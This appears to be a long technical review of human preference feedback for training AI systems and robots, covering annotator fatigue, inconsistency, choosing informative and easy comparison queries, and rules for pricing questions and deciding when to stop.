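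Studies conflict on how tiredness affects people's answers. Swait and Adamowicz (2001) used entropy to measure the difficulty of a choice, and argued that people choose differently as difficulty and accumulated effort grow. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in "Not bored yet", looked for fatigue in several surveys and found no clear downward trend in scale from one choice to the next. They concluded that earlier worries about fatigue were possibly overstated. Kaufmann and colleagues, however, cite work by Jeong and co-authors that found severely altered answers late in a survey, and work by Hart and co-authors on tired people who bias their answers to avoid further burden.

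Part of the conflict may come from learning. People usually need a few questions to understand the options and decide what matters to them, which raises β. If fatigue lowers it later, a test for a steady trend could find nothing. The length of the task must matter too. A choice survey may stop after about a dozen questions, while the contractors who trained Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots compared several hundred pairs or more. Finding no trend over twelve choices is reassuring for someone who wants to personalise a kitchen robot with twelve questions, but a developer can infer little from it about the thousandth comparison.

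There is little direct evidence about fatigue in people training AI systems. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured it in feedback for reinforcement learning. Shahriari and colleagues' video-description experiment comes closer, because quality dropped late in a way that is consistent with fatigue. However, correcting sentences, as participants did there, takes more work than choosing between two clips.

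### Hard pairs and tired people

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) examines how human answers change as a system improves. The researchers trained a simulated walker to stand, walk or run, using ten rounds of feedback on pairs of clips. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. For comparison, the researchers trained other walkers on labels from a program that always chose the clip that scored higher on the task's official reward function.

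The table gives each walker's performance as a percentage of what an ordinary learning algorithm achieved when it received the official reward directly.

| Task | After the first round: human labels | After the first round: synthetic labels | After the last round: human labels | After the last round: synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 66% | 54% | 61% | 96% |
| Walk | 87% | 69% | 80% | 91% |
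| Run | 101% | 96% | 53% | 60% |

Human labels worked better at the start and worse at the end. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggle to guide the walker once both clips resemble the target behaviour. Yet agreement between people, measured by Fleiss' kappa (where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The researchers take this as a sign that the choices had become easier, which is in tension with their other explanation.

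Random error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If each of 50 people independently erred 20% of the time, the majority would almost never be wrong. The majority could still be wrong if error rates were much closer to 50%, and the program detects differences in reward too small for a person to see. But people may also have shared a view of good standing or walking that differed from the official one. The walker that learned to "walk" from human labels ran instead, with both feet off the ground at once. The official reward was also used both to produce the synthetic labels and to score every walker, which gave the synthetic labels an advantage.

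None of this measures fatigue. People could join and leave whenever they liked, so a late round of training was not necessarily late in anyone's session, and the researchers did not track how individuals changed.

Disagreement also did not reliably show which questions were worthless. After the first round, Metcalf and colleagues trained walkers on only the 100 pairs with the highest agreement. These walkers did worse than walkers trained on 100 random pairs when learning to stand (55% against 66%) and to walk (56% against 87%), but slightly better when learning to run. The pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results on all three tasks. Discarding every pair on which people disagree is therefore too crude a way to avoid hard questions.

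De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what people read before choosing between two chatbot answers. They blurred the text so that participants had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. Three hundred people each judged ten pairs, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

In 54% of trials, participants re-read something, most often the answer they eventually chose. People who agreed with each other re-read more often. Those who disagreed went back and forth between the two answers more often and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315, so taking longer did not mean a more reliable answer.

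People also skipped an average of 22 words at the end of the answer they rejected and 16 at the end of the one they chose. Each person did only ten trials, so a long session can hardly be the cause. The skipping looks more like an ordinary way to save effort, and it didn't seem to do much harm, since people who disagreed had read about as much of the text as people who agreed. But it could still favor an answer with a serious mistake in its last sentence.

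De Langis and colleagues found no bias towards the first or second answer, but they could easily have missed a shift of one or two percentage points. With about 3,000 choices, the standard error of the share going to the first answer is about 0.9 points. Their result is therefore consistent with the 2% effect among Bing's experienced judges.

### When there was no settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of the answers people give to help train chatbots don't reflect real preferences. They examined the datasets PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a request is.

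The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person scored exactly the same exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and 14 a constructed one. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, these examples don't show how often people contradict themselves. In the paper's main analysis of PRISM, 20% of similar pairs received conflicting scores, but 55% did in an appendix analysis that applied the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool.

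The PluriHarms analysis tested whether wording affected people's scores, using three pairs of requests that meant the same thing. A person's two scores for a pair differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. A single researcher decided how the prompts in each pair compared, and with so few pairs, the percentages could change considerably for other requests.

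The abstract makes a stronger claim, but both of its numbers are doubtful. It says that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. The 13 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The flipped verdicts are covered in an appendix, which describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators. Verdicts changed for 17 prompts when all five came from the consistent half, and for 11 when all five came from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% fits either 17 flips among about 91 prompts or all 28 flips among about 150. If there were about 150 prompts, the figure combines two different comparisons, and removing inconsistent annotators flips only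 about 11% of verdicts (17 of 150).

The measure of inconsistency also doesn't account for the fact that requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary within random groups of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones could therefore count as inconsistent, while someone who rates them all 90 would look reliable. This could help explain why the annotators classed as consistent gave higher harm ratings.

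*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone misreports their choice. Fifty participants each chose the better of two chatbot answers 20 times. After four of the choices, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it and asked them to explain why. In 91% of the 200 cases, the explanation did not mention the swap. But some explanations described the answer the person had actually chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, so people sometimes noticed a swap without objecting to it.

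The experiment shows that people will often defend a choice they did not make. Because the swap came after the choice, it does not show that their original choices were wrong or that another way of asking would have changed them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied the effect of how people are asked more directly, and Wu cites their work as evidence that simple changes of wording or display shift people's answers.

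Wu also trained reward models on labels with deliberate errors. Reversing a random 10% of the labels lowered one model's accuracy on clean test pairs by less than one percentage point, so a routine accuracy check would probably miss the problem. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed what the models learned, whereas reversing those on the clearest 30% left most of it intact. This suggests that errors on hard questions are especially harmful, but the test exaggerates the harm because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, while a person who guesses on close pairs still gets half of them right.

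Ghafouri and colleagues, Wu, and de Langis and colleagues study inconsistency, constructed preferences and reading habits, but none of them tests fatigue. Repeating a few questions could help separate these from tiredness. If people contradict themselves about as often at the start of a session as at the end, on questions of similar difficulty, fatigue is probably not the cause. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's questions, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget and gives the annotators 5% more work.

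## Choosing questions that are informative and easy to answer

A designer can do little about how tired people are, but the system can choose questions that people are able to answer. Active learning uses earlier answers to choose each query, instead of choosing at random. If it is done carelessly, it makes the questions harder, because the pairs for which the system's predictions are least certain are often ones a person can't tell apart.

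*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast to move when it reaches for a plate. The owner's favourite speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, and the robot starts with every value equally likely. To rule out as many speeds as possible with one answer, it asks whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, since a correct answer would eliminate half the range. But a real owner can't see the difference between those two speeds, so the answer is close to random.

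### Volume removal

The rule behind such questions is volume removal, which was popular in robotics at the time. To apply Bayes' rule to an answer, the system first multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer. This reduces the total probability, and the size of the reduction is the "volume" that the answer removes.

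Take a query with two options, and let p be the probability, averaged over all the weights the system still considers possible, that the person picks A. If they pick A, a total of p remains, so the answer removes 1 − p. If they pick B, it removes p. Therefore

expected volume removed = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. Now suppose the robot shows the same clip twice. Whatever the person's preferences, they pick each copy half the time, so p is exactly one half and the query gets the highest possible score. An empty question is as good as any other under this rule. With K options the score is 1 minus the sum of the squared choice probabilities, and K identical options again reach the maximum, 1 − 1/K. (The printed proof squares the probabilities before averaging them instead of after, which doesn't match the formula the researchers compute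 with, but identical options come out on top either way.)

Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to search programs usually missing the highest-scoring questions, which are worse. The programs stop instead at one of the score's many local peaks, where the two options at least differ.

### Subtracting the person's own uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, the expected fall in the system's uncertainty about the weights. They rewrite it in a form that shows why it favours answerable questions:

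information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, as before. H(answer) is the system's uncertainty about which option the person will pick. The term after the minus sign is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's weights w were known, averaged over all the weights that are still possible under the system's model. This remaining uncertainty comes from the person's own wavering between the options. A good query is therefore one that the person can answer confidently but the system can't predict.

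In the earlier example, the owner cares either about keeping the cup away from the stove or about speed, each with a probability of 50%. The table compares five questions the robot might ask.

| Picks A if the stove matters | Picks A if speed matters | Volume removed | System's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 bits |
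| 60% | 40% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| 95% | 95% | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 bits |
| 95% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.21 bits |

Volume removal gives the top three questions the same score, although one provides more than twenty times as much information as another and the third provides none. The question with 95% in both columns is very easy to answer but also provides no information, because everyone answers it the same way.

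The information gain formula averages over possible people, so it can select a question that most people would find easy but the person in front of the robot finds impossible. In the bottom row, an owner who cares about the stove would answer easily, while one who cares about speed would be guessing. Bıyık and colleagues therefore go too far when they write in their introduction that information gain favours questions people can answer confidently whatever their preferences.

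The same calculation works for the plate. If the owner's reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from their favourite speed, and they choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, asking about 4.9 and 5.1 yields about 0.007 bits, while asking about 2 and 8 yields about 0.76. An owner whose favourite is 5 would still find it hard to choose between 2 and 8, but most owners would not.

To use the rule, the system samples possible weights from its current beliefs (100 sets in these experiments). For each candidate pair of behaviours, it computes how someone with each set of weights would answer, works out the two entropies, and keeps the pair with the largest difference. The researchers had it search 500,000 pairs. This takes about as much computing as volume removal. The system chooses only one question ahead, since finding the best whole sequence is intractable in general. Bıyık and colleagues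 show that, under idealised conditions, choosing one question at a time gathers 90% of the information in the best sequence with at most about 2.3 times as many questions. They also let the designer subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, so that the system stops when no question's gain exceeds its penalty.

### Simulated users and a Fetch robot

Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal on all four simulated tasks, whether or not users could answer "about equal." The tasks were an abstract control problem, a car driving near another car, a robot tossing objects into baskets, and a Fetch robot reaching for something among obstacles. Each task had 100 simulated users with randomly drawn weights.

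The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers under information gain than under volume removal, especially to the early questions. But they gave only slightly fewer than when the system asked questions at random, so most of the advantage in ease comes from volume removal's questions being unusually hard. The simulation is also limited evidence of how hard people would find the questions, because a simulated user errs when the choice formula makes the two options nearly equal, and information gain was designed to avoid such questions.

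The user study had 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. In each task, participants answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. After every question, they rated their agreement with the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me" from 1 to 7 and said whether they could tell the options apart.

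People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart. Information gain avoided this problem, though the difference was statistically significant only for driving and tossing. In those two tasks, participants also watched the final behaviour the system had learned under each rule and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers skipped this test for the Fetch, the physical robot, because computing the best movement would have taken too long, so the study doesn't show whether the Fetch learned better from information-gain questions. Participants also didn't answer random questions, so the study can't show whether information-gain questions feel easier than random ones.

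"Easy" here also means only that the choice formula predicts a confident answer. If each pair has a clear winner, comparing two one-minute videos counts as being as easy as comparing two still pictures, although the videos take far longer to watch. The participants' ratings confirm that people notice the difference between the two rules, but a single item about choosing doesn't measure time, effort or frustration, and the researchers did not use a workload questionnaire.

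The formula also works only as well as its model of the person, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. A neural network may give very different scores to two clips because of a detail that no viewer would notice, so the system expects a confident answer when the person can't choose between them. This may have happened in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), which chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed most. These pairs often looked identical to people, so the researchers let participants skip them and mixed in more randomly chosen pairs, which gives up some of the benefit of selecting pairs by disagreement.

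*DAPPER* (2025) measured how people's ability to tell two options apart depends on how similar the options are. The researchers gave participants a target behaviour, so that one option was always correct, and varied how far apart the two options were on a numerical scale. At the lowest separations, people judged about 60% of pairs indistinguishable. Above 0.4 on the scale, every participant could tell every pair apart. When people saw a difference, they picked the right option more than 80% of the time at every level of separation. A designer could run a short test like this before training and have the system discard pairs below the threshold, instead of relying on the choice formula to predict which differences people can perceive. In his later thesis, Bıyık calls choosing intuitive questions "arguably the most challenging part" of learning from comparisons.

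### Asking which pair is easier to compare

Another approach is to let the person choose the easier question. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, introduced the distinguishability query, which shows two pairs of behaviours. The person first says which pair is easier to tell apart, then picks the better option in that pair only.

People's judgements about which comparison is easier indicate how strong their preferences are. If someone finds it easier to choose between A and B than between C and D, the gap in reward between A and B is probably larger. Ordinary comparisons reveal the strength of a preference only indirectly, through how often people contradict themselves.

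Strength of preference matters when a system has to take risks. Suppose a robot's owner prefers fast coffee delivery to slow delivery, and slow delivery to a spill. The robot can go slowly and never spill, or go fast and spill one time in ten. The owner's ranking isn't enough to determine which is better. Going fast is worth it only if the difference in value to the owner between fast and slow delivery is more than a ninth of the difference between slow delivery and a spill. Knowing which of two differences is larger helps the robot estimate how they compare. Feng and colleagues report that their method is particularly useful in classical control tasks, where strength of preference matters in this way.

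It is less clear whether this lowers the load, because the person has to watch four behaviours. If each clip lasts ten seconds, the person watches for 40 seconds instead of 20. In the spacecraft study by Koppol and colleagues, people already found two videos harder than one. The person also has to remember all four clips well enough to judge one comparison against the other.

Two ordinary comparisons are a fairer benchmark, since they also involve four clips and two decisions. If the better option leads by 4 in one pair and by 0.5 in the other, an answer about the clear pair can provide up to 0.87 bits about which option is better, and an answer about the close pair only 0.04. The person can therefore skip the close pair with almost no loss of information, and that hard comparison is replaced by an easy judgement about which pair is easier to compare. The saving disappears when both pairs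 are about equally difficult, because it is then hard to tell which is easier. A system would have to select pairs that differ in difficulty, and Feng and colleagues include a selection scheme that weighs information against ease.

Feng and colleagues write in their abstract that the query is "expected to reduce the cognitive load on the labeler". The plain-language summary of *Comparing Comparisons* presents the reduction as fact. Neither supports it with a workload rating or an answering time.

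*Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (2020) describes a related method for labelling images, in which annotators said which of two images of written characters was harder to label. One annotator found this easier than labelling the images for two queries but difficult for a third. Another comment was that the choice is easy if you can read one of the two images, which fits the arithmetic above, where the question works when the two difficulties differ. These comments are anecdotal, and choosing between two still images takes much less viewing than choosing between two pairs of videos.

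### Options that are too far apart

Information gain with the usual choice formula can also favour extreme options. In the plate example, the most informative pair is 0 and 10 metres per second, by a tiny margin over 2 and 8, although one robot never reaches the plate and the other moves at a sprinter's pace. In the formula, people become more and more certain of their choice as the difference in reward grows, so nothing stops the system from proposing such pairs.

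Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people answer unreliably at both ends: very similar options are hard to tell apart, and very different ones lack common ground for comparison. They represent a user's ideal as a point and each option as another point, and assume that the user prefers whichever option is nearer. If D(A) and D(B) are the squared distances of the options from the ideal, their formula is

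P(person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(D(B) − D(A)) / (σ√(D(A)² + D(B)²))))

where σ sets how noisy the person's judgements are. Dividing by the distances means that an advantage matters less when both options are far from what the person wants. Consider someone whose ideal room temperature is 21°C. The table gives the chance that they pick the warmer of two temperatures, with σ set to 0.3. The comparison column puts the plain difference in squared distance into the Bradley–Terry formula.

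| Options | Bradley–Terry formula | Formula with distance-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
| 19.9°C and 20.1°C | 60% | 71% |
| 19°C and 21°C | 98% | 97% |
| 10°C and 30°C | Almost 100% | 71% |

Under the new formula, the moderate pair is the easiest. This seems right for the example, since someone who shivers at 10°C and sweats at 30°C may have no firm view about which is worse. But the formula doesn't quite capture the argument about common ground, because it treats a wide pair as hard only when both options are bad. If one option is exactly 21°C, the formula predicts the same 97% however extreme the other option is.

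The researchers then derive a method, Info-Synth, that constructs a query instead of searching through a pool. It places two options at equal distances on opposite sides of the current estimate of the ideal point, along the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain, and searches only for the best distance between them. If the system can offer only items from a fixed collection, further steps find an existing pair that is nearly as informative.

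They tested this in three settings. On artificial data, Info-Synth learned faster than another method of constructing queries, but its lead was clear only when answers were noisier. They note that the other method was not designed for their formula. The second test used one randomly selected user's recorded preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. A version of Info-Synth adapted to fixed collections predicted that user's preferences about as well as a full search through the pairs, and chose its questions much faster. In the third test, the system tuned the controller of a simulated wheeled robot. Info-Synth did best in every experiment, though the full search sometimes came close.

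These results show savings in computing time and, in some settings, in the number of queries, but they don't show whether people become less reliable when options are far apart. Participants in *DAPPER* kept getting better at telling options apart as the separation grew, but the researchers had told them which target to aim for, so they always had a basis for comparing the options. Testing whether reliability falls would require asking people about their own preferences over increasingly extreme pairs and repeating some of the questions.

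### Changing the scene

A selection rule can pick only from the behaviours it is given. If the routes in a delivery robot's neighbourhood offer no trade-off between grass and gravel, no question about that neighbourhood will reveal which the owner prefers. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the information-gain rule but changes where the candidate behaviours come from.

The method first draws several different sets of weights from the system's current beliefs. For each set, it computes the best path for someone with those preferences. It then picks the most informative pair of paths. An outer search alters the scene, for example by changing the surface of a road or moving objects on a table, to find the one where the best pair is most informative.

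In simulations with 10 artificial users, the rewards CRED learned had a final correlation with the true rewards of 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a cluttered table and 0.906 for delivering food through streets. Removing either the hypothetical preferences or the altered scenes made learning slower or less accurate. In the street task, however, a simpler method that used random paths in random scenes did about as well as CRED.

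Tung and colleagues then had 25 people use CRED and two other methods for the table and street tasks. One was the simpler method with random paths and scenes. The other was modelled on Christiano and colleagues' approach. It used a single fixed scene and followed the system's best guess about the person's preferences, with some random exploration. Participants answered six queries per task, with the paths drawn as arrows on a picture of the scene.

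| Median result | CRED | Random paths and scenes | Best-guess paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with intended rewards, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with intended rewards, streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| "It was easy to choose", 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| NASA-TLX workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED was significantly better than both alternatives on every measure, except that its lead in accuracy over random paths and scenes on the table task was not significant. This is stronger evidence about burden than Bıyık and colleagues had, because it adds a workload questionnaire to the same question about ease.

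The random-path result is the most useful one for anyone who relies on simulations, because in the street task the method was competitive when artificial users answered the questions but clearly worse when people did. Its paths did not have to reach the goal, which gave the system more varied behaviour to learn from but, according to Tung and colleagues, made the paths harder for people to interpret. An artificial user does not have this difficulty, because it only adds up a path's features. Every path in CRED is the best one for somebody, so people can probably see what each is meant to achieve.

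The researchers assigned participants preferences instead of asking for their own, so that there would be a correct answer to compare with. They told participants to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. The correct answer also included exact weights for other features, such as path length, which the instructions only partly conveyed. Some of the errors may come from people filling in these gaps differently. Static arrows also take only a moment to read, and the differences in workload might be larger or smaller with videos of a moving robot.

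### Using what the robot already knows

Often a robot has been taught something before it asks its first question. *Asking Smarter Questions* begins with a person who has demonstrated how to carry a mug of coffee, keeping it well away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it came to someone nearby. The robot can learn the person's wishes about the laptop from these demonstrations, but they are misleading about the bystander. If the robot trusts them on both points, it wastes its first questions on correcting the error.

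The researchers instead sort the task's features into three groups and adjust the robot's prior, or starting beliefs, for each. The robot keeps what it learned about features the person taught well. It discards the evidence about neglected features and treats a wide range of weights as possible for them. It assumes a weight near zero for irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple. Since nearly all the uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, the ordinary information-gain rule selects questions about them without modification.

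In simulation, this informed prior raised the reward of the robot's behaviour by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active learning. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one configuration. When the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence and performed worse at first, until the answers made up for the lost information.

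The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. The choice formula then includes only the neglected features. In simulation, these explanations helped at first, but when the person had neglected only one feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. Answers that ignore the laptop can teach the robot to avoid the bystander, but not how to balance the bystander against the laptop.

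Twelve people took part in the user study. Each tried the ordinary and informed priors, both with and without an explanation. For each of these four combinations, they answered 10 questions on each of two tasks, or 80 questions per person. The researchers told participants the four goals of the task and showed them three good examples. The researchers also gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test what happens when the robot's diagnosis is wrong.

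Both the informed prior and the explanations improved what the robot learned (p < 0.001 for each), and combining them helped more than their separate effects would predict. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and lowered NASA-TLX workload (p = 0.002). The informed prior had no detectable effect on workload (p = 0.985), so answering ten of the better-chosen questions was about as much work as answering ten ordinary ones. The prior would save people effort only if the robot used the improvement to ask fewer questions.

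This seems to conflict with CRED, where better questions did lower the workload. A likely reason is that the two studies used different baselines. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the ordinary questions also came from the information-gain rule, so they already avoided most of the pairs that nobody can judge. The methods that CRED beat asked people about aimless paths or paths that hardly differed in anything important. Once a system has stopped asking bad questions, making its questions more informative may not make each one much easier to answer.

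Participants did not clearly prefer the explanations when they ranked the four versions (p = 0.231), though both versions with an explanation had better average ranks than both without. One said it was "definitely easier to teach the robot" when they knew what the robot was unclear about. Another was unsure how much weight to give the named feature, and a third liked deciding for themselves how to balance the goals. The researchers suggest widening the person's attention again as the robot becomes less uncertain, but have not yet tested this with people.

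The researchers compared the questions with demonstrations by 12 other people, who had guided the arm by hand. Answering questions was clearly less demanding physically, but overall workload was not significantly different, averaging 17.4 for the questions and 24.2 for the demonstrations (p = 0.205). A 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 4 points in favour of demonstrations to 18 in favour of questions. Physical demand alone accounts for about two thirds of the difference, and without that subscale the averages were 20.1 and 22.7 (p = 0.658). The comparison also somewhat favours the questions because it leaves out the conditions without explanations, which participants had found more work. For someone who can move a robot arm comfortably, these data give little reason to expect that answering ten questions about each task will feel easier.

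## Putting a price on a question and deciding when to stop

In these user studies, the researchers decided beforehand how many questions each person would answer. A system that can estimate how much it will learn from the next answer could instead stop when the answer is no longer worth the person's time. This is the purpose of the penalty that Bıyık and colleagues let designers subtract from a question's information gain. If the penalty, or cost, of question Q is c(Q), the system looks for the question with the highest net value:

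net value = information gain − c(Q)

The system asks the question if its net value is zero or more, and otherwise stops. Costs can differ between questions, so a designer can set a higher cost for comparing two long clips than for comparing two short ones.

Suppose the best available question at each step has the expected gain shown here, in bits:

| Question | Expected gain | Net value at a cost of 0.10 | Net value at a cost of 0.20 |
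|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.12 |

At a cost of 0.10 per question, the system asks four questions and gets 1.66 bits for a total cost of 0.40. At 0.20, it asks three and still gets 1.51 bits. Doubling the cost makes little difference here because the gain from each new question falls quickly. If the gains started at 0.19 bits and fell by only 0.01 each time, the system would ask ten questions at a cost of 0.10 and none at 0.20.

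### The stopping theorem

Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that when no single question is worth its cost, a series of questions won't be worth its cost on average either, so a system that stops at that point doesn't stop too soon. The total information from a series is the gain from the first answer, plus whatever the second adds to the first, and so on. On average, a later answer adds no more than it would if the system asked that question now, because earlier answers may already have covered part of it. (Mathematicians call this property submodularity.) The net value of the series is therefore at most the sum of the net values the questions have now. If even the best of these is negative, so is the sum. Conversely, if the best net value is zero or more, the system loses nothing on average by asking that question and then stopping.

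The argument works for a list of questions fixed in advance, but the system chooses each question based on earlier answers. Suppose a kitchen robot is 65% sure that a guest drinks coffee and not tea. Half of coffee drinkers take milk, and half of tea drinkers take lemon. The robot can ask "Coffee or tea?", "Would you like coffee with milk?" or "Would you like tea with lemon?", at a cost of 0.95 bits each. Their expected gains are 0.93, 0.91 and 0.67 bits, all below the cost, so under the rule the robot asks nothing. But if it asks "Coffee or tea?" first, it learns which follow-up to ask, and that follow-up has an expected gain of a full bit. Together the two questions have an expected gain of 1.93 bits, at a cost of 1.90.

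The theorem is therefore too strong as stated, although the loss in this example is only 0.03 bits and the rule may be a good approximation in practice. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that information gain lacks the stronger form of submodularity that covers questions chosen based on earlier answers. They drop the earlier paper's guarantee for choosing one question at a time but keep the stopping theorem.

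### Costs that change during a session

The proof also assumes that a question takes the same effort whenever the system asks it. If the effort only rises as the person tires, the system can still safely stop when it has a fixed list of questions, because a question that isn't worth the effort now will be worth even less later. But fatigue may affect which question it should ask, because a tiring question makes all the later ones harder, and a system that looks only one step ahead doesn't take that into account.

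Practice is more of a problem because it can make the system stop too early. Suppose the first question costs 0.20, because the person has to work out what the clips show, and later ones cost 0.05. If three questions would provide 0.18, 0.15 and 0.12 bits, the first has a net value of −0.02, so the system asks nothing. Asking all three would have provided 0.45 bits at a cost of 0.30, a net value of 0.15. This is realistic, since the people who corrected video descriptions for Shahriari and colleagues sped up mostly early in the session.

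Rest, like practice, can make later questions easier to answer. If the person will be fresh tomorrow, a negative net value tonight is a reason to pause rather than stop for good. The system could handle both cases by planning several questions ahead and forecasting the effort each will take, but that requires a model of how quickly this person learns and tires.

### Converting seconds into bits

The system subtracts the cost of a question from an amount of information measured in bits, so someone has to express the person's effort in bits too. If an answer takes ten seconds, a cost of 0.10 bits means one bit is worth 100 seconds of the person's time. Information theory gives no reason to prefer 100 seconds to 20 or 500.

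Bıyık and colleagues chose the constant in their cost by simulation. For each of 100 simulated users, they found the point where learning levelled off, meaning that three successive scores for how well the system knew the user's weights were within 0.02 of each other. They calculated the constant that would make the net value zero at that point, then used the average of these constants on 100 new simulated users. The system stopped at close to the best total net value in all four simulated tasks. This shows that the rule can detect when learning slows down, but the constant doesn't measure what a person's time is worth.

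They tried a cost that was the same for every question and one that was lower when the two options differed mainly in a single feature, on the theory that people find such questions easier to interpret. Neither cost included answering time or rated effort. Everyone in the user study answered the same number of questions, so they never tested the stopping rule with people.

Even an accurate figure for effort wouldn't account for how useful each bit is. A bit that determines whether a robot carries hot coffee over a laptop is more useful than one that settles a preference that will never affect what the robot does.

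### What an answer is worth to a decision

Decision theorists instead value a question by how much its answer is expected to improve the final choice. Raiffa and Schlaifer set out this idea in 1961 and Howard developed it in 1966:

value of information = expected value of the best choice after the answer − value of the best choice now

Suppose an assistant has to book a morning or an evening flight. The right one is worth $100 to the traveller and the wrong one $60, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the traveller prefers the morning. Booking the morning flight now is worth $84 on average. A reliable answer would raise this to $100, so the question is worth $16, which the assistant can compare with the value of a minute of the traveller's time. If the evening flight is full, the question is worth nothing, although the answer would still carry 0.97 bits of information.

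The two approaches can also disagree when both flights are available. Say the assistant is already 95% sure that the traveller prefers the morning flight, and the traveller misreads the question 10% of the time. The expected information gain is 0.12 bits, so a system that asks whenever the gain exceeds 0.10 bits would ask. But even if the traveller answered "evening", the assistant would still be 68% sure about the morning. It would book the morning flight whatever the answer, so the question has no value.

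Looking only one question ahead can also mislead a system that uses this measure. If the assistant asks twice and the traveller's mistakes are independent, two answers of "evening" would make the evening flight the better bet, at 81%. Together, the two questions are worth about $1.24, though the first alone is worth nothing. The stopping theorem therefore doesn't carry over to the value of information.

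In 2000, Chajewska, Koller and Parr applied the value of information to questions about people's preferences. Their system asked the most valuable question at each step and stopped once the expected loss from making a recommendation immediately was small enough. In 2002, Boutilier treated the questions and the final decision as a single planning problem. With this approach, a system can identify when two questions are worth asking together, but the plan is much harder to compute.

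The conversion problem is smaller here because people can say roughly what a better flight is worth to them in money or time. But it remains in most preference learning, where the system values outcomes with a learned reward. Like a bit of information, a unit of reward has no natural equivalent in seconds.

### Forty comparisons for everyone

Most studies avoid deciding when to stop by fixing the number of questions in advance. Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, had 13 people choose between three-second vibrations on an Xbox controller. The vibrations varied in intensity, rhythm, sharpness and the balance between the controller's two motors. Each participant made 40 comparisons, replaying the vibrations as often as they liked, and rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5. The system chose pairs by information gain and gave less weight to choices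 that participants were unsure about.

The 40 comparisons took an average of 12 minutes 43 seconds, or about 19 seconds each. The mean NASA-TLX scores, on a scale from 0 to 20, were low:

| Subscale | Mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Effort | 7.69 (6.49) |
| Mental demand | 5.15 (3.72) |
| Temporal demand | 3.00 (3.39) |
| Physical demand | 2.54 (2.82) |
| Performance (higher is worse) | 2.23 (2.98) |
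| Frustration | 1.62 (2.18) |
| Overall | 3.71 (1.80) |

Participants varied widely around these averages, particularly in effort, where the standard deviation is almost as large as the mean. Forty comparisons may have been easy for most of them and hard work for a few.

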